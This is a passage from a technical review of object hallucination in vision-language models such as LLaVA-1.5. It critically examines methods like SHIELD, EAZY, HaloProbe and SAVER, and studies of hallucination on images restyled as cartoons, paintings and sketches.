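The evidence for each part of this argument comes from testing LLaVA-1.5 on POPE questions about COCO images. In one test, Huang and colleagues measured the norm, or vector length, of each image token and divided the largest norm in each image by the average. The higher this ratio, the larger the share of hallucinated answers. They think that tokens with large norms reflect patterns common in the encoder's training data and draw the language model's attention away from details.

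In another test, they replaced the images with random noise, so the right answer to every question was "no". LLaVA-1.5 still often answered "yes", especially about cars, chairs and tables. They call this tendency inherent bias.

Finally, they made tiny adversarial changes to the images, and LLaVA-1.5's F1 score fell sharply after a few steps of the attack.

### How SHIELD edits the tokens

SHIELD has one correction for each problem. Its formulas leave out the projector, but two of the corrections use CLIP's text encoder, so they make the most sense when applied to the image encoder's output before projection.

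To counter the large tokens, SHIELD first asks the unmodified model to describe the image. CLIP's text encoder turns this caption into vectors $c_j$, and each image token $x_i$ gets a weight between 0 and 1 according to its best match among them:

$$W_i = \mathrm{norm}\Bigl(\max_j \cos(x_i, c_j)\Bigr), \qquad x_i' = (1+W_i)\,x_i$$

The formula can double the length of a token that matches the caption well, while leaving a poor match about the same. It never shrinks a token, so a very large one loses influence only if other tokens grow more, and it grows too if it matches the caption best. CLIP was trained to compare whole images with whole texts, so high similarity between a patch and a single word is also an uncertain sign that the patch shows that object.

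To remove the inherent bias, SHIELD runs $K = 32$ noise images $n_k$ through the encoder $E$ and subtracts the average result:

$$x_i'' = x_i' - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} E(n_k)_i$$

The third correction is contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions for two versions of an image. SHIELD alters the image slightly to make it match its own caption as poorly as possible, and passes the altered version through the encoder to get tokens $\bar{x}$. With $\ell$ for the language model's score for a possible next word $y$, the final probabilities are

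$$p(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl[(1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid x'') - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid \bar{x})\bigr]$$

with $\alpha = 2$. Suppose "fork" scores 5.2 and "bowl" 5.0 on the corrected image, and the attack leaves "fork" at 5.0 but lowers "bowl" to 2.0. The combined scores are 3 × 5.2 − 2 × 5.0 = 5.6 for "fork" and 3 × 5.0 − 2 × 2.0 = 11.0 for "bowl", so the model says "bowl". The method assumes that a word whose score survives the attack had little support in the image.

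SHIELD also applies a plausibility constraint, which excludes any word less than 0.35 times as probable as the most probable one.

### Fewer invented objects in captions, mixed results on POPE

Huang and colleagues asked three models to describe 500 COCO photographs in detail. The share of captions with an invented object ($\text{CHAIR}_s$) fell from 48.8 to 36.6% for LLaVA-1.5, from 54.6 to 40.4% for InstructBLIP and from 49.2 to 28.9% for Qwen-VL. They then added the parts of SHIELD to LLaVA-1.5 one at a time:

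| Version | $\text{CHAIR}_s$ | $\text{CHAIR}_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 48.8 | 14.2 |
| + plausibility constraint | 50.2 | 13.8 |
| + contrastive decoding | 46.4 | 12.8 |
| + re-weighting | 40.4 | 11.0 |
| + noise subtraction | 36.6 | 10.3 |

The total improvement is too large to be due to chance. The individual steps are less certain, because with 500 captions a score near 40% has a standard error of about two points. Each part's contribution may also depend on the order in which the parts were added. The values of $K$, $\alpha$ and the attack's learning rate are each the best in tests on CHAIR itself, so the final score may be slightly optimistic.

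On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR fell from 9.2 to 6.4 while Cover rose from 41.3 to 46.1, so the improvement doesn't come from mentioning fewer objects. By the estimate used earlier for synthetic copies, the number of invented objects per annotated object fell by about a quarter.

On POPE, accuracy rose for every model, but the two kinds of error tell a more complicated story. Working back from accuracy and F1 gives these shares of all questions on the adversarial split, in per cent:

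| Model | Accuracy | Absent object, "yes" | Present object, "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.9 → 82.5 | 7.4 → 12.1 | 13.7 → 5.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 75.8 → 82.2 | 13.6 → 9.5 | 10.6 → 8.3 |
| Qwen-VL | 82.2 → 84.3 | 4.1 → 7.5 | 13.7 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 86.2 → 87.4 | 5.5 → 3.3 | 8.3 → 9.3 |

With SHIELD, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL recognise more of the objects that are present but also invent more. InstructBLIP and Qwen3-VL invent fewer.

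The baseline matters here because Huang and colleagues had the models without SHIELD pick each word at random according to its probability. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) shows that the plausibility constraint makes this sampling close to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word and is much more accurate on POPE. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) finds that the constraint also brings longer answers closer to greedy ones. SHIELD's 12.1% of false "yes" answers would be a reduction from the 17.6% that Xu, Zhu and colleagues measured for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 on the same split. The constraint doesn't explain the CHAIR results, since it left $\text{CHAIR}_s$ slightly worse when used alone.

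### Is the encoder the cause?

A correction can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. For the noise images, an obvious alternative explanation is that the language model assigns a high probability to people and furniture in any picture and outputs "yes" when the tokens carry no clear information.

Huang and colleagues tested this by asking LLaVA-1.5 the same question ten times about each of 15 objects. Given a noise image, the model answered "yes" all ten times for a person, eight times for skis, and at most three times for any other object. When they replaced the image tokens themselves with noise, no object got more than two "yes" answers. The answers about people and skis therefore depend on what the encoder produces from noise. But random vectors may differ so much from real image tokens that the language model answers "no" by default, whereas the encoder's output for a noise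 image may resemble its output for an ordinary photograph closely enough to trigger the language model's usual biases.

The objects don't clearly fit the theory either. Skis are hardly a dominant object in web images, though grainy noise might look like snow. Cars, chairs and tables are common in COCO, and common objects come up most often in POPE's random split because half its questions are about objects in the original photographs. If the researchers counted "yes" answers without dividing by the number of questions, common objects would top the list even if the model said "yes" equally often to everything.

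Swapping components would help separate the explanations. If the encoder is responsible, two VLMs with the same encoder and different language models should hallucinate the same objects in noise, and changing the encoder should change those objects. One could also test the encoder alone by checking whether it places a noise image closer to "a photo of a car" than to other texts.

The success of noise subtraction doesn't prove the theory, because the average noise token also contains whatever all of the encoder's outputs have in common. As controls, one could subtract the average token of ordinary photographs, or a random vector of the same length. If the theory is right, subtraction should also mainly remove the objects the model reports in noise. The group says 64 noise images worked less well than 32 because the average approaches zero as $K$ grows. If it did, noise images would have no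 representation in common, and there would be no fixed bias to subtract.

The link between high-norm tokens and errors is only a correlation. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) finds that these tokens appear mainly where a patch resembles its neighbours, as in a plain background, and that fewer than ten neurons are consistently highly active at them. This pattern looks more like a by-product of how the encoder computes than a bias towards particular objects. A photograph with a large plain background may also have small objects, which are harder to recognise, and that alone could explain the correlation.

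High-norm tokens could still plausibly cause hallucinations by drawing attention away from informative tokens. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that an image typically has three to five high-norm tokens, and that each receives about seven times as much attention from the language model as an ordinary token (1.13% against 0.15%). In an example from *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026), the ten tokens that some attention heads attended to most were all background, and the informative token got a tenth as much attention. But five tokens at 1.13% each receive less than 6% of the attention in total, so on average most of it goes elsewhere. One could test the effect directly by shrinking the highest-norm tokens to the average norm without changing their direction, doing the same to randomly chosen tokens, and counting hallucinated objects after each edit.

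Sensitivity to adversarial attacks is even weaker evidence, because most neural networks share it and the attacks are designed to find the most harmful change. Random changes of the same size would be a suitable control. In a more direct intervention, Xu, Zhu and colleagues found that adding noise, lowering the resolution or using a weaker encoder reduced LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%. Worse visual features cause more errors, but these figures combine invented objects with missed ones and don't explain the errors on clear photographs.

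The finding in *NoLan* that CLIP alone could usually answer the questions LLaVA-1.5 got wrong seems to clear the encoder. But most of those errors were probably misses. With CLIP's accuracy $A = 0.830$, precision $P = 0.837$ and recall $R = 0.983$, the share $p$ of these questions that concerned present objects follows from

$$1 - A = p\left[(1-R) + R\,\frac{1-P}{P}\right]$$

which gives $p \approx 0.82$. For the other 18%, where LLaVA-1.5 had invented an object, the same figures imply that CLIP also "detected" the object about 85% of the time. So for invented objects, the test points towards the encoder. It can't prove the encoder's guilt, because CLIP's answer depends on how much similarity the researchers required before counting an object as present, and a low threshold would produce many false detections.

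### Removing a few tokens

In *EAZY*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the image tokens responsible for each hallucinated object. They first measured how much of LLaVA-1.5's attention to the image fell on the object it was naming, using 500 COCO photographs with marked objects. The share was highest in layer 15 of the language model's 32 layers, and above 55% from layer 10 to layer 25.

They then traced invented objects the same way. LLaVA-1.5 described a fruit stand as having apples and oranges, but it had neither. They found the 14 image tokens that received the most attention from those words and set them to zero after the projector. The new description left out both fruits and correctly mentioned kiwis. Zeroing just three tokens, all from an area showing papayas, was enough. In other pictures, they traced an invented television to a microwave and an invented laptop to a black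 notebook.

To test this more widely, they collected 200 COCO images on which LLaVA-1.5 reliably hallucinates, with 284 invented and 333 real objects. Zeroing the five most attended tokens for each invented object removed 74% of them. Zeroing eight removed about 80%, compared with about 10% of real objects treated the same way.

EAZY turns this difference into an automatic correction:

1. The model describes the image, and the software finds the object words.
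2. It zeroes the most attended tokens for all of these objects, and the model describes the image again.
3. Objects missing from the new description count as hallucinated.
4. The software restores the original tokens, zeroes only those linked to the hallucinated objects, and the model writes the final description.

On 500 COCO images, this reduced $\text{CHAIR}_s$ from 49.6% to 38.8% for LLaVA-1.5, from 55.8% to 26.6% for Shikra and from 32.8% to 26.8% for LLaVA-NeXT. For LLaVA-1.5, it removed an average of nine of the 576 tokens.

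The researchers did not zero the same number of tokens elsewhere in the image, which would have been an important control. Any change to the input can change the description, and they had chosen only images whose original descriptions contained invented objects, so the number of those particular objects could only fall. They did try replacing the same tokens with other values. The average image token removed 67% of the inventions, and a random token from the image removed 63%. These results show that the effect does not depend on using zeros, but they do not show that the chosen positions matter.

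Che and colleagues also estimate that "visual bias" causes 80% of hallucinations, because 80% of the invented objects disappeared from the output when they added heavy noise to the images. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that reports a microwave because the image shows a kitchen will also stop reporting it when noise hides the kitchen. As *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, an object's disappearance when the image changes shows that the model is sensitive to the image, but not whether it identified the object correctly.

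The results were nearly the same wherever in the pipeline they removed the tokens. LLaVA-1.5's $\text{CHAIR}_s$ was 38.8% when they zeroed the tokens after the projector, 40.4% when they zeroed them before it, and 39.0% when they blanked the image patches themselves. This suggests that the misleading information comes mainly from those patches and not from the rest of the image. They conclude that the problem comes from the image and has little to do with the encoder or projector, but the comparison doesn't rule out the encoder. If the encoder mistakes a papaya for an apple, hiding the papaya prevents that mistake too.

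### Position and repetition

Many studies of hallucination compare how much attention real and invented objects receive. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) shows that such comparisons can be misleading. In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 5,000 COCO photographs, real objects received more attention on average than invented ones. But among objects at the same position in the description, invented objects usually received as much attention or more.

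This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when one splits the data into groups. Attention to the image declines as a description goes on, and invented objects tend to come late. Suppose early objects get 10 units of attention if real and 11 if invented, and late objects get 4 and 5. If 80% of real objects come early but only 20% of invented ones do, the averages are 8.8 for real objects and 6.2 for invented ones, even though invented objects get more attention at each position.

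Repetition has a similar effect. The first mention of an object draws more attention than later ones, and descriptions repeat real objects more often than invented ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and invented objects largely disappeared.

This criticism doesn't directly apply to EAZY, because it ranks tokens for one word at a time and doesn't compare how much attention different words get. But position and repetition could still explain part of the difference between 80% and 10%. An object mentioned once, late in a description, may drop out after any small change, while one mentioned three times has three chances to remain in it. A fairer test would match real and invented objects on position and number of mentions.

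HaloProbe is a classifier that estimates whether each object word is correct. It uses the word's position and repetition, the model's confidence, and the model's attention in every layer and head. It was right for 90.0% of object words, compared with about 84.6% for always guessing "real". Without attention, accuracy fell to 84.4%, so detailed attention patterns are useful even though average attention is a poor guide. Zohrabi and colleagues compare their 90.0% with EAZY's 78.8%, but only 54% of the objects in EAZY's test were real, so always guessing "real" would be right much less often there.

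HaloProbe can also be used to reduce hallucinations without editing any image tokens. When GPT-5 removed the flagged objects from the finished descriptions, LLaVA-1.5's $\text{CHAIR}_s$ fell from 51.6 to 17.6%. Without position and repetition as classifier inputs, it fell only to 37.4%. For Qwen3-VL, the full method reduced it from 24.8 to 12.2%. HaloProbe beats both SHIELD and EAZY on LLaVA-1.5 without changing the encoder, so a large drop in CHAIR is weak evidence by itself of where hallucinations start.

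### Look-alikes and expectations

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, also found no systematic difference in attention between real and invented objects. They studied layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5's language model, and used the logit lens to examine what the most attended tokens represent. This method converts a token's vector inside the language model into the words it most resembles. The tokens gave word fragments such as "suit" and "lug" for a real suitcase, but didn't give "phone" for a phone the model had invented.

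A detector based on this mismatch had a precision of 78.7% and a recall of 79.6%, so the pattern is common but has many exceptions. The fruit stand is one exception, because the logit lens decoded the three papaya tokens as "apple" and "orange". In such cases, the image tokens already contain the wrong object in readable form. A mismatch suggests the error arises later, although the logit lens can miss information that the language model uses.

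Wang, Yang and colleagues classified hallucinated objects by cause. They covered the most attended patches in the image and had the model describe it again. If the object disappeared from the description, they attributed the hallucination to visual uncertainty, as when the model calls a round, ceramic-looking area a bowl. If the object remained and attention moved elsewhere, they attributed the hallucination to context, as when the model adds a microwave to a kitchen. Visual cases outnumbered contextual ones by about two to one across 500 images.

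Two-thirds is close to the 74% of hallucinated objects that EAZY eliminated by removing image tokens. But neither method tests whether hiding other parts of the image would have the same effect, so some "visual" cases may have disappeared by chance. Some cases in the contextual group may also be misclassified, because a kitchen might contain a second appliance that looks like a microwave. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) finds scattered attention for hallucinated objects and attributes the hallucinations more to language priors than to the encoder, whereas Che and colleagues saw both scattered and concentrated attention.

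Two other methods don't use attention to choose what to change. *DO-Bench* (2026) tests context and perception separately by making several versions of one scene, including some with a typical object removed and others cropped to an unusual object that is present. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find the components that change the answer. Suppressing the components it linked to hallucination reduced object hallucination by up to 76% across five models and lowered accuracy by at most two points.

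If hiding a few patches removes most invented objects, compression or a generator's fingerprint is unlikely to be their main cause. Such traces usually extend across the whole image, so hiding nine of 576 tokens would leave them almost intact. A better explanation is that the model mistakes an object in the picture for a similar one, such as a papaya for an apple. Traces could still make the resemblance more convincing, but none of these studies tested this by varying the compression, camera or origin of the images.

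## Photographs redrawn as cartoons, paintings and sketches

Redrawing a photograph as a cartoon keeps the scene but changes colours and textures across the whole picture. Style is therefore a non-semantic cue, although a visible one. *BenchLMM* (2023), an early test set, included artistic styles, which most VLM tests left out. Colourful zebras, for example, are common in such styles. *SAVER* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2025) restyled photographs and found that VLMs then invented more objects. However, restyling also makes a picture synthetic and can damage its objects, so it is hard to tell whether the style itself caused the increase.

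### Thirteen models, five styles

The researchers chose COCO photographs with at least five labelled objects and used InstantStyle, a style-transfer tool, to redraw each one as a cartoon, a video-game scene, graffiti, a painting and a sketch. They checked the pairs by hand and removed low-quality ones so that the photograph's labels would fit every version. The set has 1,800 images. These are apparently 300 photographs with five restyled versions each, since nearly all the caption scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, or one in 300.

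Thirteen VLMs described each picture in detail. The table gives $\text{CHAIR}_i$ and then $\text{CHAIR}_s$ for five of them, in per cent.

| Model | Photograph | Sketch | Game | Painting | Cartoon | Graffiti |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7 / 16.7 | 5.6 / 17.7 | 7.5 / 23.0 | 6.7 / 20.0 | 10.3 / 29.0 | 7.9 / 21.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.2 / 18.3 | 7.0 / 13.3 | 7.9 / 14.3 | 11.3 / 19.3 | 13.5 / 25.3 | 13.1 / 18.7 |
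| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.8 / 26.7 | 11.4 / 37.7 | 9.1 / 31.7 | 11.2 / 34.7 | 12.0 / 43.3 | 11.4 / 37.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.0 / 19.7 | 10.2 / 35.0 | 8.3 / 30.3 | 10.2 / 30.7 | 13.2 / 42.7 | 14.8 / 39.3 |
| Fuyu | 10.8 / 48.7 | 19.8 / 57.7 | 17.1 / 60.7 | 17.7 / 55.0 | 17.7 / 60.3 | 24.7 / 61.3 |

$\text{CHAIR}_i$ was higher for the redrawn images than for photographs with every model and style, and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ was higher in 62 of 65 comparisons. The second result is more useful because naming fewer real objects can't raise $\text{CHAIR}_s$. LLaVA-1.5 mentioned an unlisted object in about 80 of 300 captions for photographs and 130 for cartoons.

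Two of the three exceptions are Gemini's scores on game-style pictures and sketches. Gemini mentioned an unlisted object in about 43 captions for game-style pictures and 40 for sketches, compared with 55 for photographs, and differences of that size could be chance. Its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ went up, probably because it named fewer objects. If each caption with an unlisted object had exactly one, Gemini named about 3.0 objects per photograph and 1.8 per game-style picture. The third exception is Phi-3-V on graffiti (20.7% against 22.3%).

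The relative increase was larger when the models were asked for a one-sentence caption. LLaVA-1.5's $\text{CHAIR}_i$ rose from 2.6% on photographs to 9.1% on cartoons, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.7% to 6.2%. A single sentence mostly covers the main objects and leaves little room for the language prior to add others, so some of the errors probably involve prominent objects that the models misidentified or that the restyling changed.

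### Yes-or-no questions

Li, Kong and colleagues also asked POPE questions about the same pictures, a test they call Style-POPE. On the synthetic copies discussed earlier, nearly all of the POPE accuracy that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL lost came from missed objects, but the result is different for restyled pictures. The table shows how often the models missed objects and how often they reported absent ones on the random split, as percentages of all questions, calculated from precision and recall. The models used SAVER, the researchers' correction method, which is explained later in this section.

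| Model | Error | Photograph | Cartoon | Graffiti | Painting | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Absent object, "yes" | 8.2 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Present object, "no" | 3.6 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| InstructBLIP | Absent object, "yes" | 4.6 | 11.1 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| InstructBLIP | Present object, "no" | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Absent object, "yes" | 18.4 | 33.3 | 33.5 | 28.6 | 31.2 |
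| MiniGPT-4 | Present object, "no" | 6.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

All three models hallucinated more objects in every style than in photographs. On cartoons, InstructBLIP's false "yes" answers more than doubled, though it missed fewer objects that were there. LLaVA-1.5 shows the same pattern with Deco, an older correction method (15.7% false "yes" answers on photographs, 22.8% on cartoons), so SAVER probably isn't the cause.

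Objects that the style-transfer tool added to the pictures are also unlikely to explain these results. In the random split, the absent objects have no particular connection to the scene, so the tool would rarely add the one a question mentions. On the adversarial split, where the absent objects suit the scene, LLaVA-1.5's rate of false "yes" answers hardly changed (22.6% on photographs, 21.8 to 24.4% on restyled pictures). Restyling therefore seems to make LLaVA-1.5 worse at ruling out objects that don't belong in the scene, but not much more likely to report absent objects that would fit.

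### A model without an image encoder

Fuyu-8B offers a rough test of whether CLIP-type encoders are to blame, because it has no image encoder (*Unveiling Encoder-Free Vision-Language Models*, 2024). A single linear projection turns image patches into vectors that go straight into the language model.

CLIP-type encoders are not the only source of hallucination on restyled pictures, since Fuyu, which doesn't have one, also hallucinated more on them. Its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ rose from 10.8% on photographs to 24.7% on graffiti, the largest increase of any model in percentage points. Some of that increase may come from naming fewer real objects, since its $\text{CHAIR}_s$ rose proportionally much less, from 48.7% to 61.3%. Averaged over the five styles, Fuyu's $\text{CHAIR}_s$ was 10.3 points higher than on photographs, the same increase as for LLaVA-1.5, which has a CLIP encoder.

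The effect can therefore occur without a separate encoder. But the same effect can have different causes in different models, so Fuyu's results don't rule out the encoder as the cause in LLaVA-1.5. Fuyu also learns visual features from its training data, and its language model's layers could learn to rely on photographic texture as an encoder could.

Fuyu is also a weak model, which complicates the comparison. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) notes that it scored well below the best models of similar size from around the same time. *PaliGemma* (2024) says that Fuyu's developers published no training details or ablations. The same paper describes a better-matched pair, Google's PaliGemma with its SigLIP encoder and a version with the encoder removed. The version without an encoder did much worse on ordinary benchmarks, but it had seen at most 1 billion image–text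 pairs, while SigLIP had seen 40 billion before it became part of PaliGemma. Training such a pair on equal amounts of data and testing both models on restyled pictures would be much more informative than testing Fuyu.

### What the style-transfer tool does to a picture

*InstantStyle* (Wang, Spinelli and colleagues, 2024) builds on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. An add-on called IP-Adapter extracts features from a reference picture, such as a watercolour, and feeds them to the generator alongside a text prompt. To restyle an existing photograph, *InstantStyle* adds ControlNet, which makes the generator follow the photograph's outlines.

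The reference picture's features describe its content as well as its style, so objects from it can appear in the result. Wang, Spinelli and colleagues call this content leakage and show examples with balloons and a white cat. They greatly reduce it by feeding the features only into the part of the generator that mainly controls colour, material and atmosphere. A newer method, *CLeaR* (2026), still produces leakage and artefacts in some cases. As with objects added to the synthetic copies, a VLM that correctly mentioned a leaked cat would get a worse CHAIR score.

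Restyling can also damage the objects in the original photograph. *InstantStyle-Plus* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2024) reports that a stronger style often undermines the structure of the content, and that outlines alone leave out fine detail. An apple and an orange have almost the same outline, so a repainted orange could easily end up looking like an apple.

Li, Kong and colleagues checked the images manually, which should have caught errors such as cats leaking into pictures and buses going missing. This is an advantage over the automatic filters that Gao and colleagues used for their synthetic copies. But a checker who has just seen the photograph may accept a smudge as a spoon, and Li, Kong and colleagues don't report how many pictures they rejected.

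CHAIR's word matching could add further false alarms. It can count "orange" as a fruit when a caption means the colour, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. Captions of brightly coloured cartoons and graffiti may well mention orange more often. But LLaVA-1.5's $\text{CHAIR}_i$ also rose on sketches, to 11.4%, and sketches usually have little colour, so colour words can't explain the whole increase.

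### Style, damage or a generator's fingerprint?

Comparing the styles helps to limit how much of the increase in hallucination a generator's fingerprint could explain. InstantStyle made all five versions, so any fingerprint should be about equally strong in each. Yet GPT-4o's $\text{CHAIR}_i$ was 5.6% on sketches and 10.3% on cartoons. If the fingerprint adds the same amount in every style, it can account for at most the smallest increase, which is 0.9 points for GPT-4o (sketches) and 2.3 for LLaVA-1.5 (game style). The rest must then come from the style itself or from damage to the objects. The fingerprint's effect could differ between styles if, for example, heavy pencil texture hides it.

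Texture is a plausible reason for style to matter. An encoder that recognises dogs mainly by their fur would lose that cue in a cartoon with flat colours. Researchers measure this reliance with pictures that have the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match the shape and the texture. If an encoder labels 30 of 100 such pictures by shape, 50 by texture and 20 as something else, its shape bias is 30/80, or 37.5%. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard encoders mostly followed texture, while encoders trained with guidance from language relied more on shape. This suggests that encoders like CLIP, which learn from captions, may also rely more on shape.

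The measure is flawed because transferring a texture often transfers some shape with it. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which outlines from the texture's source remain visible, so an answer that seems to follow texture may follow shape instead. The measure also leaves out the 20 pictures that the encoder got entirely wrong, which are the most relevant to hallucination.

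### Turning the pictures back into photographs

The comparison needs a control in which InstantStyle regenerates each photograph in a photographic style. Comparing the original with this regenerated photograph would show the effect of regeneration, including the generator's fingerprint and any damage to objects. The effect of the cartoon style would then be the difference between the regenerated photograph and the cartoon, provided that InstantStyle damages the objects equally in both.

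In a small version of this test, Li, Kong and colleagues used a style-transfer model to convert 50 restyled pictures, apparently ten per style, back into photographic images.

| Style | $\text{CHAIR}_i$, restyled → photographic | $\text{CHAIR}_s$, restyled → photographic |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 19.5 → 13.7 | 70 → 50 |
| Game | 9.1 → 12.0 | 40 → 30 |
| Graffiti | 10.6 → 9.3 | 40 → 20 |
| Painting | 16.0 → 17.4 | 40 → 30 |
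| Sketch | 19.1 → 19.0 | 40 → 40 |
| Average | 14.9 → 14.3 | 46 → 34 |

They conclude that style itself causes hallucinations, not just noise from the transfer. The evidence is thin, because the drop in $\text{CHAIR}_s$, from 23 captions with an invented object to 17, could easily be chance, and average $\text{CHAIR}_i$ hardly changed.

The converted images also had a $\text{CHAIR}_i$ of 14.3%, whereas none of the 13 models scored above 10.8% on ordinary photographs. This suggests that regenerating the images, rather than changing their style, caused much of the increase. However, the 50 pictures may have been harder than average, and the researchers give no scores for the 50 original photographs.

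Converting a picture back also can't restore detail that the first conversion removed. *ArtFlow* (2021) showed this by applying older style-transfer methods 20 times in a row, after which hardly any detail of the original picture was recognisable. Regenerating the original photograph once would avoid the second round of damage.

Unusual images that no generator has touched can also help separate the effects of style from those of synthetic origin. Li, Kong and colleagues tested models on 100 photographs paired with depth maps of the same scenes, and on 100 paired with thermal images. Depth maps show distance instead of colour. With SAVER, InstructBLIP answered 82% of the questions correctly for the photographs and 50% for the matching depth maps. Judging by its scores, it invented objects 10 times and missed them 8 times with the photographs, compared with 18 and 32 times with the depth maps.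 An unfamiliar appearance can therefore cause many errors without a generator. Most of the errors on depth maps were misses, which are likely because a depth map contains far less information than a photograph. LLaVA-1.5 scored the same on thermal images as on the matching photographs.

### A correction inside the language model

SAVER changes how the language model chooses each word and leaves the image tokens alone. It relies on a "Style-Aware Score", which measures how strongly the vectors at the image positions suggest a word. The method uses the logit lens to get word probabilities at each image position $p$ in layer $l$, and adds up the probabilities for a word $c$:

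$$\text{SAS}_l(c) = \sum_{p=1}^{P} \text{softmax}\bigl(Z_l^{(v)}\bigr)_{p,c}$$

$Z_l^{(v)}$ holds the word scores at the $P$ image positions. Nothing in the formula refers to style. The researchers describe the score as lying between 0 and 1, but a sum over hundreds of positions can fall outside that range, so their program probably rescales it. In MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, the score was higher on average for objects in the picture than for absent ones.

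For each new word, SAVER takes three steps:

1. It keeps only the most probable candidates, at most 20 in the standard setting.
2. It finds the layer $l^*$ in which any candidate has the highest Style-Aware Score, and calls that score $\gamma$.
3. It adds a share of that layer's word scores to the final ones: $\hat{z} = z^{N} + \alpha\gamma\, z^{l^*}$.

Suppose the final scores are 6.0 for "car" and 5.8 for "bus", while the chosen layer gives 3.0 and 4.0. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, "car" gets 6.0 + 0.3 × 3.0 = 6.9 and "bus" gets 5.8 + 0.3 × 4.0 = 7.0, so the model outputs "bus". The scores in $z^{l^*}$ come from the position where the model is generating text, not from the image positions. The image positions therefore only determine which layer SAVER uses and how much weight it gets. The researchers call these layers early, but the standard setting uses layers 20 to 29, which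 are well past the middle of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers.

The next table compares $\text{CHAIR}_s$ under ordinary greedy decoding and under SAVER. The first column gives the average over the five styles, and the gap is the difference between restyled pictures and photographs.

| Model | Restyled | Photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 37.0 → 30.7 | 26.7 → 26.0 | 10.3 → 4.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 37.3 → 28.5 | 25.0 → 21.3 | 12.3 → 7.2 |
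| MiniGPT-4 | 34.5 → 28.0 | 31.0 → 24.0 | 3.5 → 4.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 25.1 → 21.3 | 19.3 → 13.0 | 5.8 → 8.3 |

SAVER reduced hallucination in all four models, but it narrowed the gap between photographs and restyled pictures in only two. In MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.6, it helped at least as much on photographs as on restyled pictures, and LLaVA-1.6 did worse on cartoons with SAVER than without it (31.7% against 27.0%). SAVER therefore seems to correct a general tendency to invent objects rather than a problem specific to style. Deco, which also draws on intermediate layers but has no Style-Aware Score, did about as well on LLaVA-1.5, with an average $\text{CHAIR}_s$ of 29.6% over all six sets, compared with 30.0% for SAVER.

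The gap also depends on caption length. These tests limited captions to 64 tokens. When Li, Kong and colleagues raised the limit to 512, LLaVA-1.5's gap in $\text{CHAIR}_s$ shrank to 2.1 points with SAVER and 0.6 with Deco. In a longer caption, the model has more chances to mention objects that its language prior suggests but that are not in the picture, even if the picture is an ordinary photograph.

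The success of a correction inside the language model suggests that some errors arise, or at least become final, in its last layers. But the encoder may still contribute to them. An intermediate layer can favour "bus" only if the image tokens or the preceding text provide some evidence for it. A cartoon bus might produce a signal strong enough to put "bus" ahead in layer 22 but too weak to outweigh the language prior in later layers. In that case, a clearer signal from the encoder would have prevented the error.

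### Current models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and no published study appears to have repeated the matched comparison with models from 2026. SAVER's approach may also transfer poorly to newer models. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested Internal Confidence, a score closely related to the Style-Aware Score, as a detector of invented objects in captions of COCO photographs. The table compares its AUC (50 is guessing) with that of a detector that uses only the position of the object's word in the caption.

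| Model | Internal Confidence | Word position alone |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.1 | 88.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 69.1 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 69.8 | 72.2 |

The signal is clearly weaker in the two newer models, and in all four it does no better than word position.

Recent test sets include other styles, but not in matched pairs that show the same scene in different styles. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) uses photorealistic, anime, oil-painting and science-fiction images so that a model's score doesn't depend on one style. Its sample prompts describe a police officer in a classroom for the photorealistic style and a boy with a square watermelon for the oil painting, so comparing styles would also mean comparing different scenes.

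Real artworks would avoid the problem of synthetic origin, but *CANVAS* (2026), a study of how current commercial models describe art, points out that a model may recognise a famous painting and describe it from memory. The model could then name the right objects without recognising them in the picture, so a fair test would need little-known works.

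## Unusual content, context cues and learned expectations

Generated images often show unusual things, so their content can mislead a VLM as easily as the invisible marks left by the image generator can. A model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog may be reacting to those marks or answering from what it has learned about dogs. The second explanation attributes errors to what the picture shows, what usually appears alongside it, and what the model has learned to expect.

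### Real images were harder in HaloQuest

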